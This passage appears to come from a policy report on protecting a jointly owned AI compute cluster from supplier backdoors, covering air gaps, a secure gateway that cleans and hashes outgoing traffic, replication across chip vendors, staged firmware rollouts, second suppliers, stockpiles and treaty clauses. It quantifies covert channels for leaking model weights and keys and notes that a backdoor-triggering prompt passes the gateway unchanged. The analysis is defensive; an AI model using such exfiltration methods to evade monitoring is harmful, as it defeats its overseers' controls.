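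This arrangement would suit a joint cluster. The people who know the machines best mostly work for the vendor or its contractors, and the project needs them inside, so the members that don't supply the chips should control the outer room. If the cluster were on American soil, Japanese and German guards could raise the alarm if American troops moved in, though they couldn't hold them off. If the chips had a declared lock, the other founders could then stop signing permits.

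The members also have to know that the building has no exits other than the ones they are watching. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds random inspections and tamper-resistant cameras installed by a trusted party. These are ordinary security measures, and the members could start on them while they are still debating the chips.

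Broken parts are a less obvious way for secrets to leave the cluster. A backdoor could write a secret key into permanent memory on a circuit board, and the key would leave with the board when it failed and was returned to the vendor. At the failure rate implied by Meta's training run, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would send back about 9,000 each year. Destroying them on site would be safer. Computer makers already sell contracts that let customers keep failed hard drives, but a GPU costs much more. If Nvidia refused to honour the warranty on chips it didn't get back, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $270 million a year.

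### Cutting the cluster off

An air-gapped cluster has no network connection to the outside. Baker and colleagues note that air-gapped monitoring devices can't easily send data out, and that nobody can easily send a message to many of them at once. Both advantages also apply to accelerators. An air gap therefore blocks most data theft and prevents a supplier from triggering a hidden off switch from abroad.

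Some data can still leak without a data cable. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed in 2018 that malware can send data through a computer's power cable by varying how hard the processor works. A probe on that cable picked up 1,000 bits a second, and one at the building's electrical panel picked up 10. At 10 bits a second, a model with a trillion parameters would take about 25,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take 26 seconds. In a data centre, thousands of other GPUs would drown out much of the signal, and electrical filters would weaken it further. But a backdoor could repeat the same key for months, so the members should also control the rooms where power enters the building.

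An air gap doesn't stop sabotage that needs no outside signal. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on USB drives, although the plant had no internet connection. It targeted particular equipment, changed the speed of the centrifuges and showed the operators recordings of normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010. Stuxnet was software, but a hardware Trojan with its own trigger could work the same way. The project should therefore measure power and temperature with sensors that don't rely on the suspect servers.

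The larger drawback of an air gap is that it makes the cluster awkward to use. Engineers can't log in from home, because a remote screen is a link that carries data out. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. A joint project would have to bring a similar number of people to its sites, or give them supervised terminals nearby.

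A cluster that nobody outside the building can use would also have no customers, so its models couldn't earn much profit for the members to share under MacAskill's plan.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

If some links have to stay open, the members can monitor them with network taps, which copy or record the data passing along a cable. Baker and colleagues consider taps at several levels. The connections between AI chips are the hardest to tap, because they carry terabytes a second over proprietary technology that often comes in the same package as the chip. Connections between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second, which would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds.

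Traffic crossing the data centre's border is much easier to monitor than traffic between its servers. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, has 12,500 servers, whose links could together carry 1.25 million gigabytes a second. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that such a cluster would send its customers at most about 40 gigabytes a second.

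They designed a "Secure Gateway Device" for this border. In their scenario, an operator runs the data centre, and an auditor wants proof that the operator isn't sending out the results of undeclared work. Traffic from the internet arrives encrypted, and a machine at the edge of the data centre removes the encryption. The device sits just behind that machine, before the internal network distributes the traffic to the servers. All the accelerators have to be cut off from the outside world except through this point. Outgoing traffic then goes through the following steps:

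1. The operator and the auditor generate shared random numbers in advance by committing to secret numbers and then revealing them, as the founders would when choosing chips to inspect.
2. A processor called an active warden cleans each packet of data. A packet has a payload, which is the content, and a header with addresses and other bookkeeping. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so they can hide a message. The warden overwrites them with the shared random numbers, or with zeros if they are only padding.
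3. The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can also carry a message.
4. Another processor hashes the payloads in groups and sends only the hashes to the auditor.

Without cleaning, a customer could send hidden data through the port numbers of ordinary connections. The computer that opens a connection can choose its port number fairly freely, so a customer who picks either port 5000 or 5001 sends one hidden bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. To prevent this, the warden replaces each port number and remembers the original so that replies still arrive.

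The auditor can later pick any hash and require the operator to send its stored copy of the data behind it to a separate facility. The facility repeats the computation and checks that the result has the same hash, so the auditor doesn't see the data. If the operator had sent out something else, it would have no copy that passed this check.

All this would normally need a processor that both sides trust, which the supply chain can't provide. Cankaya and colleagues instead use passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light in one fibre between two others. A splitter has no processor and needs no power, so there is nothing in it to reprogram. The auditor relies on its own hash processor, which the operator has reason to distrust. But a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that processor sends, so the operator can recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else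 is leaving. The operator also controls when the hashes are sent, in case their timing carries a message, and the auditor uses another splitter to check that the operator hasn't changed the hashes. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep either side from interfering with what it monitors.

If each hash covered a single word fragment, the auditor could hash all 200,000 or so fragments in a model's vocabulary and recognise every one that passed through. To prevent this, the paper proposes hashing at least ten fragments, or a hundred packets, together.

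The device seems inexpensive. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the staff. They estimate that a reprogrammable chip sold for about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13% of its circuits, which is enough to handle 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second of outgoing data from 100,000 GPUs. Storing a year of this data would take 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the price of the cluster, and more efficient formatting could cut the storage cost by a factor of 100 or more.

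Nobody has tested the whole device yet. A Python simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. But other groups have built traffic cleaners that run at that speed, and stock exchanges already use similar taps to record trades, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. The gaps in what the design covers are more serious. It doesn't address leaks by radio, power line or heat, or the physical security of the building, and it doesn't limit hidden messages going into the data centre.

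### Using the gateway against a supplier

Cankaya and colleagues wrote a specification for catching a dishonest operator, but the members of a joint cluster would want to detect chips with backdoors. Part of the design carries over easily. The warden cleans headers and fixes the timing whether a hidden message comes from the operator or a chip, and all nine founders could contribute to the random numbers. Each founder could also have its own splitter and check the device independently.

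The hashing works less well against a hardware Trojan. If the facility that repeats the computation uses the same model of chip, the same Trojan may produce the same altered output, and the hashes will match. Chips from another supplier wouldn't have that Trojan, but their output would differ slightly because different chips round numbers differently. The check then has to tolerate small differences, and a backdoor can hide a message in them.

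The paper puts the room for such messages at about 0.1 bits for each word fragment that a model produces. For 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 fragments a second, the hidden channel could carry

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

which is enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the attacker controls every output and the cluster runs at full capacity. It is also too pessimistic for a supplier. A dishonest operator writes the software and can choose the words, but a Trojan in a GPU's circuits sees only arithmetic and would have to steer the output of a model its designer had never seen. Altered firmware would have a somewhat better view.

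The thief also has to receive the messages. Traffic is encrypted again when it leaves the data centre, so tapping the cable outside isn't enough. The supplier's agents would have to pose as customers. If they bought 1% of the cluster's output, they would get at most 400,000 bits a second, and stealing the same model would take about 230 days, by which time the project might have a better one.

Even if the project made the outputs exactly reproducible, a backdoor could still leak keys by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 real failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. By choosing where to break off an answer of up to 8,000 fragments, a backdoor could encode 13 bits per failure. Leaking a 256-bit key would then take only 20 failures, which would occur in about five hours at the normal rate. If only 1% of the interrupted answers went to the supplier's agents,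 the leak would still take less than three weeks. The project should therefore keep important keys out of the accelerators. Baker and colleagues suggest combining untrusted AI chips with ordinary processors and network chips from suppliers the user trusts, and these trusted chips could hold the keys.

Incoming commands are the gateway's biggest weakness as a defence against a supplier. Anyone with an account could send a prompt with a sentence that triggers a backdoor. The warden would clean the packet's header but deliver the prompt unchanged. Cankaya and colleagues mention that a future device could rewrite prompts without changing their meaning, but customers would be unlikely to want that for code or legal texts.

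Limiting the speed of the outside link is cruder but works for some sites. Scher and Thiergart propose such a limit for another purpose. It would give groups of, for example, 128 chips enough outside bandwidth to send text to users but too little to take part in a large training run. At a site that only trains models, a limit of a million bits per second would make stealing a trillion-parameter model take three months. A site with customers would need a limit too high to give much protection.

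### Repeating the work on other chips

Repeating computations on another supplier's chips is the best defence against corrupted results. If Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs do the same calculation, a Trojan in one will make the results differ. Baker and colleagues say that this detects "uncoordinated" backdoors. The American government could in theory have both companies add a Trojan, but to avoid detection the two Trojans would have to produce the same wrong answer on very different hardware.

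The members could check the training without repeating all of it. They could pick a random checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), redo the work up to the next checkpoint on other chips, and compare the result with the saved model. They should choose the checkpoint only after the main cluster has saved its results, so that a Trojan can't stay inactive just for the stretch being checked. Repeating 1% of the work would add roughly 1% to the computing bill. It would almost certainly catch corruption that affects every stretch of training, but an attack on a single stretch would have a 99% chance of escaping.

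The difficulty is again rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds a 4, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add a very large number of terms, and different chips add them in different orders. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow. The members would have to compare short stretches of training and decide how much difference to accept.

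Baker and colleagues think exact agreement (deterministic replication) is feasible for finished models. The project could convert the model to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, and make all its chips round the same way when a division leaves a remainder. It would also have to record the random numbers the model used and group the same requests together. Any remaining mismatch would be a rare hardware error or a reason to investigate. Exact agreement would also close the hidden channel in the model's outputs. The conversion may make the model's answers slightly worse, and engineers would have to maintain its software for two kinds of chip.

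Recent progress on reproducible AI helps more against a dishonest operator than against a dishonest hardware supplier. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, which makes a large model give identical results every time, apparently with little loss of speed. They describe such results as holding under fixed conditions, including the same hardware. A supplier's Trojan is part of that hardware, so repeating a computation on it may not reveal the Trojan.

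The members could also imitate the suspect chip in software on a computer they trust. One expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computation as running the chip itself. At that rate, one second of a GPU's work would take nearly three hours on equally fast hardware, so the method is practical only for settling disputes over a few calculations.

*Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) describes a method that needs only one supplier. It runs differently written versions of the same program on one chip, and in rare cases also needs a third, very different version. A Trojan that waits for a particular sequence of operations may affect one version and not the others. The method covers only Trojans that change a program's results, and running everything twice would halve a cluster's speed. A joint project could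 use it on samples, or on small jobs such as checking signatures.

None of these comparisons reveals a Trojan that copies secrets without changing the results. Neither does verifiable computation, in which a chip supplies a mathematical proof that it calculated correctly. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) notes that such proofs slow the work down and don't guarantee that the chip handles secrets safely.

That paper is about building cryptographic hardware from components that nobody fully trusts, and the general idea would suit a joint project's keys well. Suppose chips from three suppliers each produce a random number, and the project adds the three modulo some large number N. Anyone who wants to predict the sum has to predict all three numbers. A supplier would therefore gain nothing by weakening the random number generator in its own chips, the backdoor that looked most attractive for a supplying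 member. These chips only make keys, so they can be small and slow, and the defence costs almost nothing compared with a second set of accelerators.

### Installing firmware in stages

The project should test new firmware on a few isolated machines, then install it on the rest in stages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours because the company had sent it to all its customers at once. That was an accident, but a deliberate attack could spread the same way.

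A joint project could install each update on 1% of its machines, wait a month, extend it to 10%, and wait again before updating the rest. Members could run their own tests at each stage, and any of them could ask for a delay. If the update disabled the chips immediately, the project would lose 1% of its computing power instead of all of it. The members would need to control the installation schedule but not the signing key, so they could do this even if the vendor refused to transfer the power to approve firmware.

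Staging also helps against some timers. Firmware that counts running hours would trigger in the first group a month before the second. To detect firmware that waits for a date, the members could set the clocks on some test machines a few years ahead. GPUs normally get the date from the rest of the system, and in an isolated cluster the members control all the clocks. An attacker could make each chip trigger at a random time, but the chips would then fail gradually, and the supplier would lose the sudden shutdown that makes a threat convincing.

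Installing updates in stages delays security patches. On the schedule above, most machines would run with a known vulnerability for two months. This is acceptable for an isolated cluster, because outsiders have trouble reaching the vulnerability. For machines that serve customers, the members might have to shorten the stages to a few days when a patch is urgent, but a supplier that wanted them to hurry could describe any update as urgent.

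### Which defence stops which harm

| Defence | Theft | Remote command | Corrupted results | Timed failure | Withheld support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint custody | Stops people carrying data out | Stops visitors giving commands on site | Little effect | Little effect | None |
| Air gap | Stops theft of weights, but keys may leak slowly | Stops nearly all | None | None | Makes missing patches less dangerous |
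| Gateway and taps | Slows theft of weights, but not of keys | Stops commands in headers, but not in prompts | None | None | None |
| Repeating work on other chips | Only theft through altered outputs | None | Finds errors larger than normal rounding | None | None |
| Staged updates | Only if tests reveal the backdoor | Only if tests reveal the backdoor | Only if tests reveal the backdoor | Limits damage from new firmware | None |

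An air gap gives the most protection against theft and remote commands, but customers can't use an isolated machine. The project could therefore divide its cluster into one part that trains new models behind an air gap and another that serves customers through a gateway. Guards could carry finished models from the first part to the second on encrypted disks. An attacker could still use a backdoor in the connected part to steal a model already on sale, but couldn't reach the unreleased ones. The project could no longer move GPUs between training and serving customers day to day as demand changed.

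The timed failure column is nearly empty because a Trojan built into the circuits needs neither a link nor an update. The members can reduce the damage by keeping checkpoints on storage from another manufacturer, so that they lose hours of training rather than the model. They can also start some machines earlier than the rest, so that if the Trojan counts running hours, those machines fail first and warn the members. But if all the accelerators come from one supplier, the members would have no accelerators left to run the saved model.

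## Second suppliers, stockpiles and supply guarantees

Buying accelerators from several companies protects a joint project against losing them all at once, and it should also give less leverage to a supplier that refuses to deliver. This requires the second source to be independent of the first. By late 2026 the project could find an alternative for most parts of an accelerator, but many of these alternatives share a foundry, a memory maker or a government with the product they would replace.

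### Other accelerators

Google's TPUs are the best substitute for Nvidia's GPUs. Customers could once only rent them in Google's cloud, which doesn't suit a project that wants to own its machines. Google now also sells them to outside customers, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*, and a version for confidential work should arrive in 2027. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce the chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. On paper, these have the computing power of 2 million H100s, nearly twice the projected size of Colossus 2.

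Most of the coming TPUs already have buyers, though. In 聯合新聞網's *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects Google to ship a total of 30 to 33 million in 2028 and 2029, and puts demand from OpenAI and Anthropic over the same period at about 26 million. A joint project would have to compete with Google's own data centres for the rest.

AMD and Amazon also design accelerators that are produced in large numbers. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to ship more than 3 million in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網, and names Meta as the main buyer of AMD's 72-GPU Helios racks. But TSMC makes the processors for Google, AMD and Amazon as well as Nvidia, and all four designers are subject to American law.

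Huawei is independent of both. Its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the current 950DT at one site, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. By Huawei's specification, a 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. DeepSeek's planned installation would therefore match about 80,000 H100s, or 4% of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that linking many chips closely makes up for their lower speed. Production bottlenecks limit how many a foreign buyer could get. The American government warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break American export law, so a project that includes the United States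 could hardly buy them.

The South Korean company Rebellions avoids TSMC by having Samsung make the processor, memory and package of its Rebel-Quad chip. On paper the chip is about as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, but Rebellions designed it for running models rather than training them. A project that used it to end its dependence on Taiwan would instead depend on South Korea for almost everything.

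European alternatives are further behind. The French company SiPearl designed a processor called Rhea1 for European supercomputers, but it isn't an AI accelerator, and TSMC makes it. DARE, a €240 million European project that began in 2025, is developing several processors, including one for AI. They use RISC-V, a set of basic processor commands that designers can adopt without paying for a licence. Designers can still keep a chip's circuits secret, though, and they still need a factory to make it.

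### Lithography and fabrication

ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but no working chips, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first working chips. SMIC uses ASML's older machines, which need more steps for each layer. Canon sells a machine that stamps patterns instead of projecting them, but no foundry is known to make advanced processors with it.

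Fabrication has more alternatives, at least on paper.

| Plant | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | 2 nm | Since late 2025 |
| TSMC, first Arizona plant | 4 nm | Running |
| TSMC, second Arizona plant | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, second Japanese plant | 3 nm | 2028 |
| TSMC, Texas (proposed) | 2 nm or better | 2031 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nm | Since late 2025 |
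| Intel, Arizona | 18A, Intel's rival to 2 nm | Since late 2025 |
| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm | Planned for 2027 |
| Terafab, Texas | Not settled | Planned for late 2028 |

TSMC is expanding abroad slowly but steadily. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the first Arizona plant already contributes to profits and that a third should begin installing machines in September 2027. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, gave the date for Japan in 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. In July, TSMC raised its American investment pledge by $100 billion to $265 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). But Taiwan will keep the newest processes for years. The Texas plant would start making 2-nanometre chips six years after Taiwan did, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion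 Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that 13 of the nearly 20 plants TSMC has under way are in Taiwan.

TSMC runs these plants, so they are second sites rather than second suppliers. They would protect a project against an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan, but not against a decision by TSMC. They also shift some of Taiwan's leverage to the United States, which could directly stop exports from Arizona.

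Samsung and Intel are separate companies with working factories, but the DIGITIMES forecast for 2027 includes no high-end accelerators from either. Moving a design to them takes a lot of work because each foundry's process needs its own layout. When Samsung and TSMC both made the A9 processor for Apple's iPhones in 2015, Apple's engineers had to produce two layouts, and the resulting chips differed in size. Apple had planned to use both foundries from the start. A project that waited until its supply was cut off to begin switching would probably lose a year or two.

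Rapidus and Terafab are still unproven. Rapidus, which Japan's government supports heavily, made its first trial 2-nanometre transistors in 2025. Terafab is Elon Musk's planned chip factory for Tesla and SpaceX. According to Observer, he expects a test chip in mid-2027 but admits the schedule is very uncertain.

### Memory, packaging and software

High-bandwidth memory already has three makers, while the memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, according to CNAS. Micron is the only one of the three based outside South Korea, but it makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. SK hynix has TSMC make the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks, so a dispute with Taiwan could interrupt the memory supply too.

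TSMC's near-monopoly on packaging may end sooner than its lead in fabrication. Kuo expects Google to use Intel's EMIB-T packaging from its ninth generation of TPUs, which Google plans to use in its own data centres from 2028. Early capacity will be limited, so the eighth generation should still make up most shipments until 2029. An alternative would already have helped in 2026, when analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's production from four million chips to three million because TSMC's packaging was in short supply. In *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief, Brackett (2026) says the American government should pay specifically for more packaging plants at home.

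Software is less of an obstacle to using a second supplier than it used to be. Developers wrote most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving them to other chips takes months. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, reports that the number of research papers mentioning AMD's accelerators rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026. Nvidia still dominates, and the count mostly reflects academic habits. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a well-staffed developer can use several kinds. A joint project could do the same if it paid for the extra engineers from the start.

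### Which substitutes are independent

| Substitute | Whose refusal it protects against | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Google or AMD accelerators | Nvidia | United States, Taiwan, South Korea |
| TSMC's plants in Arizona | Taiwan's government, in part | TSMC, United States |
| Samsung as foundry | TSMC and Taiwan | United States, South Korea |
| Intel's packaging | TSMC's packaging plants | United States |
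| Micron's memory | South Korea | United States, Taiwan, Japan |
| Huawei chips from SMIC | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | China |

The United States can block supply in every row but the last, because its export law also covers foreign chips made with American tools. Rhodium Group considers China the only country that could credibly make nearly everything itself. The only supply chain outside American control therefore belongs to China, which MacAskill's founders would be trying to compete with. Buying from several suppliers protects the members against companies, Taiwan or South Korea much better than against the United States.

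### Who gains from a second foundry

Adding a supplier can also help the wrong party. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a way to divide the value of cooperation. If the parties join one at a time, each party's share is the average value it adds by joining, taken over all possible orders.

Suppose a designer and a foundry can make chips worth 1 together and nothing alone. Whoever arrives second adds the whole value, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each one half. With a second, equally good foundry, the three can arrive in six orders.

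| Order of joining | Who adds the value |
|---|---|
| Designer, foundry A, foundry B | Foundry A |
| Designer, foundry B, foundry A | Foundry B |
| Foundry A, designer, foundry B | Designer |
| Foundry B, designer, foundry A | Designer |
| Foundry A, foundry B, designer | Designer |
| Foundry B, foundry A, designer | Designer |

The designer gets two thirds and each foundry gets one sixth. The foundries' combined share has fallen from one half to one third, and the designer has gained the difference without doing anything.

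The project's members do better when the calculation includes them as buyers, because the chips are also worth nothing without a customer. The buyers, the designer and a single foundry then get a third each.

| Suppliers | Buyers | Design | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One designer, one foundry | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One designer, two foundries | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Two designers, two foundries | 53% | 23% | 23% |

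If the members pay for a second foundry, the designer gets half of the benefit. To keep more of it, the members also need a second designer. A second American designer might not help, because the United States could give Nvidia and Google the same order. They would then count as one designer, and the buyers' share would stay at 42%. A German subsidy for a foundry that makes Nvidia's chips could therefore strengthen the United States.

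These figures assume that either foundry could make all the chips. If the second foundry can make only a fifth of them in the example without buyers, the first foundry's share falls from 50% to 43%, and the second gets 3%. Samsung or Intel might be in the second foundry's position for some years.

The Shapley value is also only one way to divide the gains. If both foundries had idle factories, they would bid against each other and might end up with almost none of the gains. In the 2026 shortage, neither would need to bid, and the designer might not gain much from having a second foundry.

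### More suppliers, more ways in

Having several suppliers makes a total shutdown less likely but a theft more likely. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of being compromised, by a backdoor for instance, and that these chances are independent. The 5% is only an illustration. With three suppliers, the chance that all are compromised is

0.05<sup>3</sup> = 0.0125%

and the chance that at least one is compromised is

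1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 14%

| Number of suppliers | All compromised | At least one compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14% |

The middle column matters for a shutdown of the whole cluster, because a supplier can disable only its own chips. If the project buys equal amounts from three suppliers, one hostile supplier can still stop a third of the machines. The right-hand column matters for theft of the model weights, because a thief needs to compromise only one kind of chip if chips of that kind hold the complete model.

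The project could limit the risk of theft by keeping its unreleased models on one supplier's chips, which brings the chance back to 5%. It could use other suppliers' chips for models already on sale, where a shutdown would cost the most revenue. If the training chips failed, engineers could move the latest checkpoint to the other chips and temporarily accept the higher risk of theft. This arrangement fits the division into an isolated training cluster and a connected one that serves customers. Encryption keys avoid the conflict between securing supply and preventing theft if the project makes them by combining random numbers from several suppliers' chips.

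The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that the three companies would act independently. If there is a 2% chance that one government orders all three to cooperate, the chance of losing everything is at least 2%, 160 times the figure in the table. Using three American designers would bring all the added risk of theft with much less of the protection against a shutdown.

### A store of spare chips

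A stockpile would give the members time to negotiate or find another supplier. To match a rival growing 2.5 times a year for t years without deliveries, a project needs a reserve of

2.5<sup>t</sup> − 1

times its installed computing power. That is 0.6 times for six months, 1.5 times for a year and 5.25 times for two years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 150,000 more in storage to keep up for a year, which would cost $4.5 billion at $30,000 each.

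The 150,000 spare GPUs would also need a data centre with about 210 megawatts of power, which would sit unused until the cutoff. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips.

Stockpiled chips also fall behind newer ones. According to Epoch AI's modelling, reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one Nvidia GB300 could serve as many requests from AI agents as eight older H200s, though in a test with a real model the GB300 reached only about half its modelled speed. Epoch AI expects a smaller gain, about 2.2 times, from the next generation, Vera Rubin. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a reserve equal to 1% of world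 capacity would equal only about 0.3% a year later.

In a shortage, however, old chips keep their price. CNAS reports that renting an H100 costs more in 2026 than it did several years ago. Meta plans to run some older data centres for longer because it can't get enough new servers. Obsolete chips are a disadvantage in the race with rivals, but a project can still use them to keep its models running for customers.

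High rents also make it expensive to leave chips idle. At $2 an hour, an H100 can earn about $17,500 a year before electricity and staff, more than half its purchase price. The project would do better to lend its reserve to universities or companies in the member states, on terms that let it recall the machines within a month. The machines would then already be installed somewhere with power. Borrowers would know the terms in advance but would still complain about a recall.

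Huawei stockpiled its own phone processors before it lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020. The stockpile lasted about two years, running out in 2022 according to Counterpoint, but a replacement made by SMIC took three years to arrive.

The owners should keep a larger reserve of small parts than of accelerators. A two-year supply of power regulators, fans and cables costs little, hardly ages and would protect the cluster from a dispute like the one over Nexperia.

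Who holds the reserve also matters. Forethought observes that the United States might stop depending on TSMC and ASML once it owned enough chips to develop AGI, so a stockpile on American soil could let the United States, the strongest member, do without its partners. Storing the chips in Japan, Germany and the Netherlands would be safer for the other members, but the chips would still come with Nvidia's firmware keys and any backdoor that the installed chips have.

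### Promises on paper

The members could also write supply obligations into the founding treaty. The possible obligations differ mainly in who could enforce them if the United States did not comply.

| Clause | Who would enforce it | Likely effect against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery guarantee | A court or arbitrator | Weak, because an export ban overrides the contract |
| Votes tied to deliveries | The other members | Moderate, if the change is automatic |
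| Cash penalty | Whoever holds the deposit | Moderate, if the money is abroad |
| Deposited designs | A second foundry | Weak, because the foundry needs American tools |
| Contributions in parts | Members that hold back their own parts | Moderate, while the United States needs those parts |
| Joint ownership of the supplier | Governments with plants on their soil | Depends on where the plants are |

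A delivery guarantee helps when a supplier would rather sell to another customer. The European Union had a weak one from the vaccine maker AstraZeneca, which had promised only its "best reasonable efforts". The company delivered about 30 million doses in early 2021 instead of the planned 120 million. That June, a Brussels court ordered it to deliver 50 million more by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose. The order came months after the doses were due, even though the European Union had a contract, a court to enforce it and a supplier with assets in Europe. For chips, the best guarantee is probably factory capacity that the project reserves and pays for in advance, as Apple and Google do.

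Such contracts do not bind governments. In March 2021, Italy used new European export rules to block a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca vaccine doses to Australia. Australia was a friendly country with a valid order, but it could not make Italy release them.

Deposited designs have an old precedent in the chip industry. Around 1981 IBM wanted a second source for the Intel processor in its first personal computer, and Intel agreed to share designs with AMD. A few years later Intel no longer needed the arrangement and refused to hand over the design of its next important processor, the 386. AMD began arbitration in 1987 and won in 1992, but by then it had already developed its own version. A joint project that waited five years for a ruling would fall too far behind. The members should therefore insist that a second foundry produce some chips from the design every year, because having the layout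 on deposit doesn't prove that the foundry can manufacture the chip.

Tying votes to deliveries would be faster. Intelsat based votes on how much each member used the satellites, so a treaty that adjusts votes by formula has worked before. A similar treaty could transfer a tenth of a supplying member's votes to the others if it missed a year's deliveries. In MacAskill's plan, once all the equity had been sold, this would cut the United States from 52% of the votes to 46.8%, ending its simple majority. South Korea would lose only about 0.2 percentage points from its roughly 2%. The penalty would therefore work best against the United States, the strongest member, provided that it couldn't vote to suspend the clause.

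The treaty could make the change automatic by basing it on the number of chips that arrive by a fixed date. Members then wouldn't have to prove that a supplier delayed chips on purpose. A supplier would also lose votes if an earthquake delayed its deliveries, but it could regain them by catching up.

Cash penalties need a deposit that the supplier can't take back. If the supplier would gain $10 billion by refusing to supply and the others had an even chance of collecting the penalty, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion. An international court can't make up for a missing deposit. In December 2022 the World Trade Organization ruled against steel and aluminium tariffs that the United States had justified on national security grounds. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to a body that couldn't hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of new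 judges for years.

Forethought leaves enforcement as a question for future work. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, but American arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get information from military satellite programmes. Intelsat awarded contracts in proportion to investment only when the bidder's price and quality were competitive. A joint project that copied this rule could promise work to each member without having to buy bad chips.

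### Contributions in parts

Members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, make most of their contributions as components. The European Union contributes almost half of the total, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States contribute about 9% each. Each component earns a credit fixed in advance, whatever it costs to make. A joint project could similarly give supplying members equity only when working chips or memory arrive. Because accelerators become outdated quickly, the credit should depend on their performance on the delivery date.

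ITER's members also share the production of important parts. Europe made ten of the large magnet coils around the reactor and Japan made nine, including a spare. Both learned how to make the coils, so the project has two suppliers, though this duplicated some work. Sharing production also seems to create strong ties between members. A large Russian magnet arrived in February 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine and while European sanctions were in force.

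The arrangement is slow, though. ITER's members originally hoped to start the reactor in 2016, but the current schedule has research beginning in 2034. Parts from different countries haven't always fitted together, and some took years to repair. ITER's magnets will still be useful in 2034, but an AI accelerator delivered eight years late would be obsolete.

ITER also shows that partners can do little about a large member that doesn't pay. The American government asked Congress for $160 million for its 2008 share, and Congress approved about $11 million. The other members kept working but had no way to force the United States to pay. It later resumed its payments.

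### Owning the supplier

Joint ownership of a supplier is the most ambitious remedy, and its best precedent is in uranium enrichment. The United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, which led to the company Urenco. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and two German energy companies own the rest. The three governments supervise Urenco through a committee whose decisions must be unanimous. Urenco has a plant in each of the three countries, so no government can cut off the other two by closing its border.

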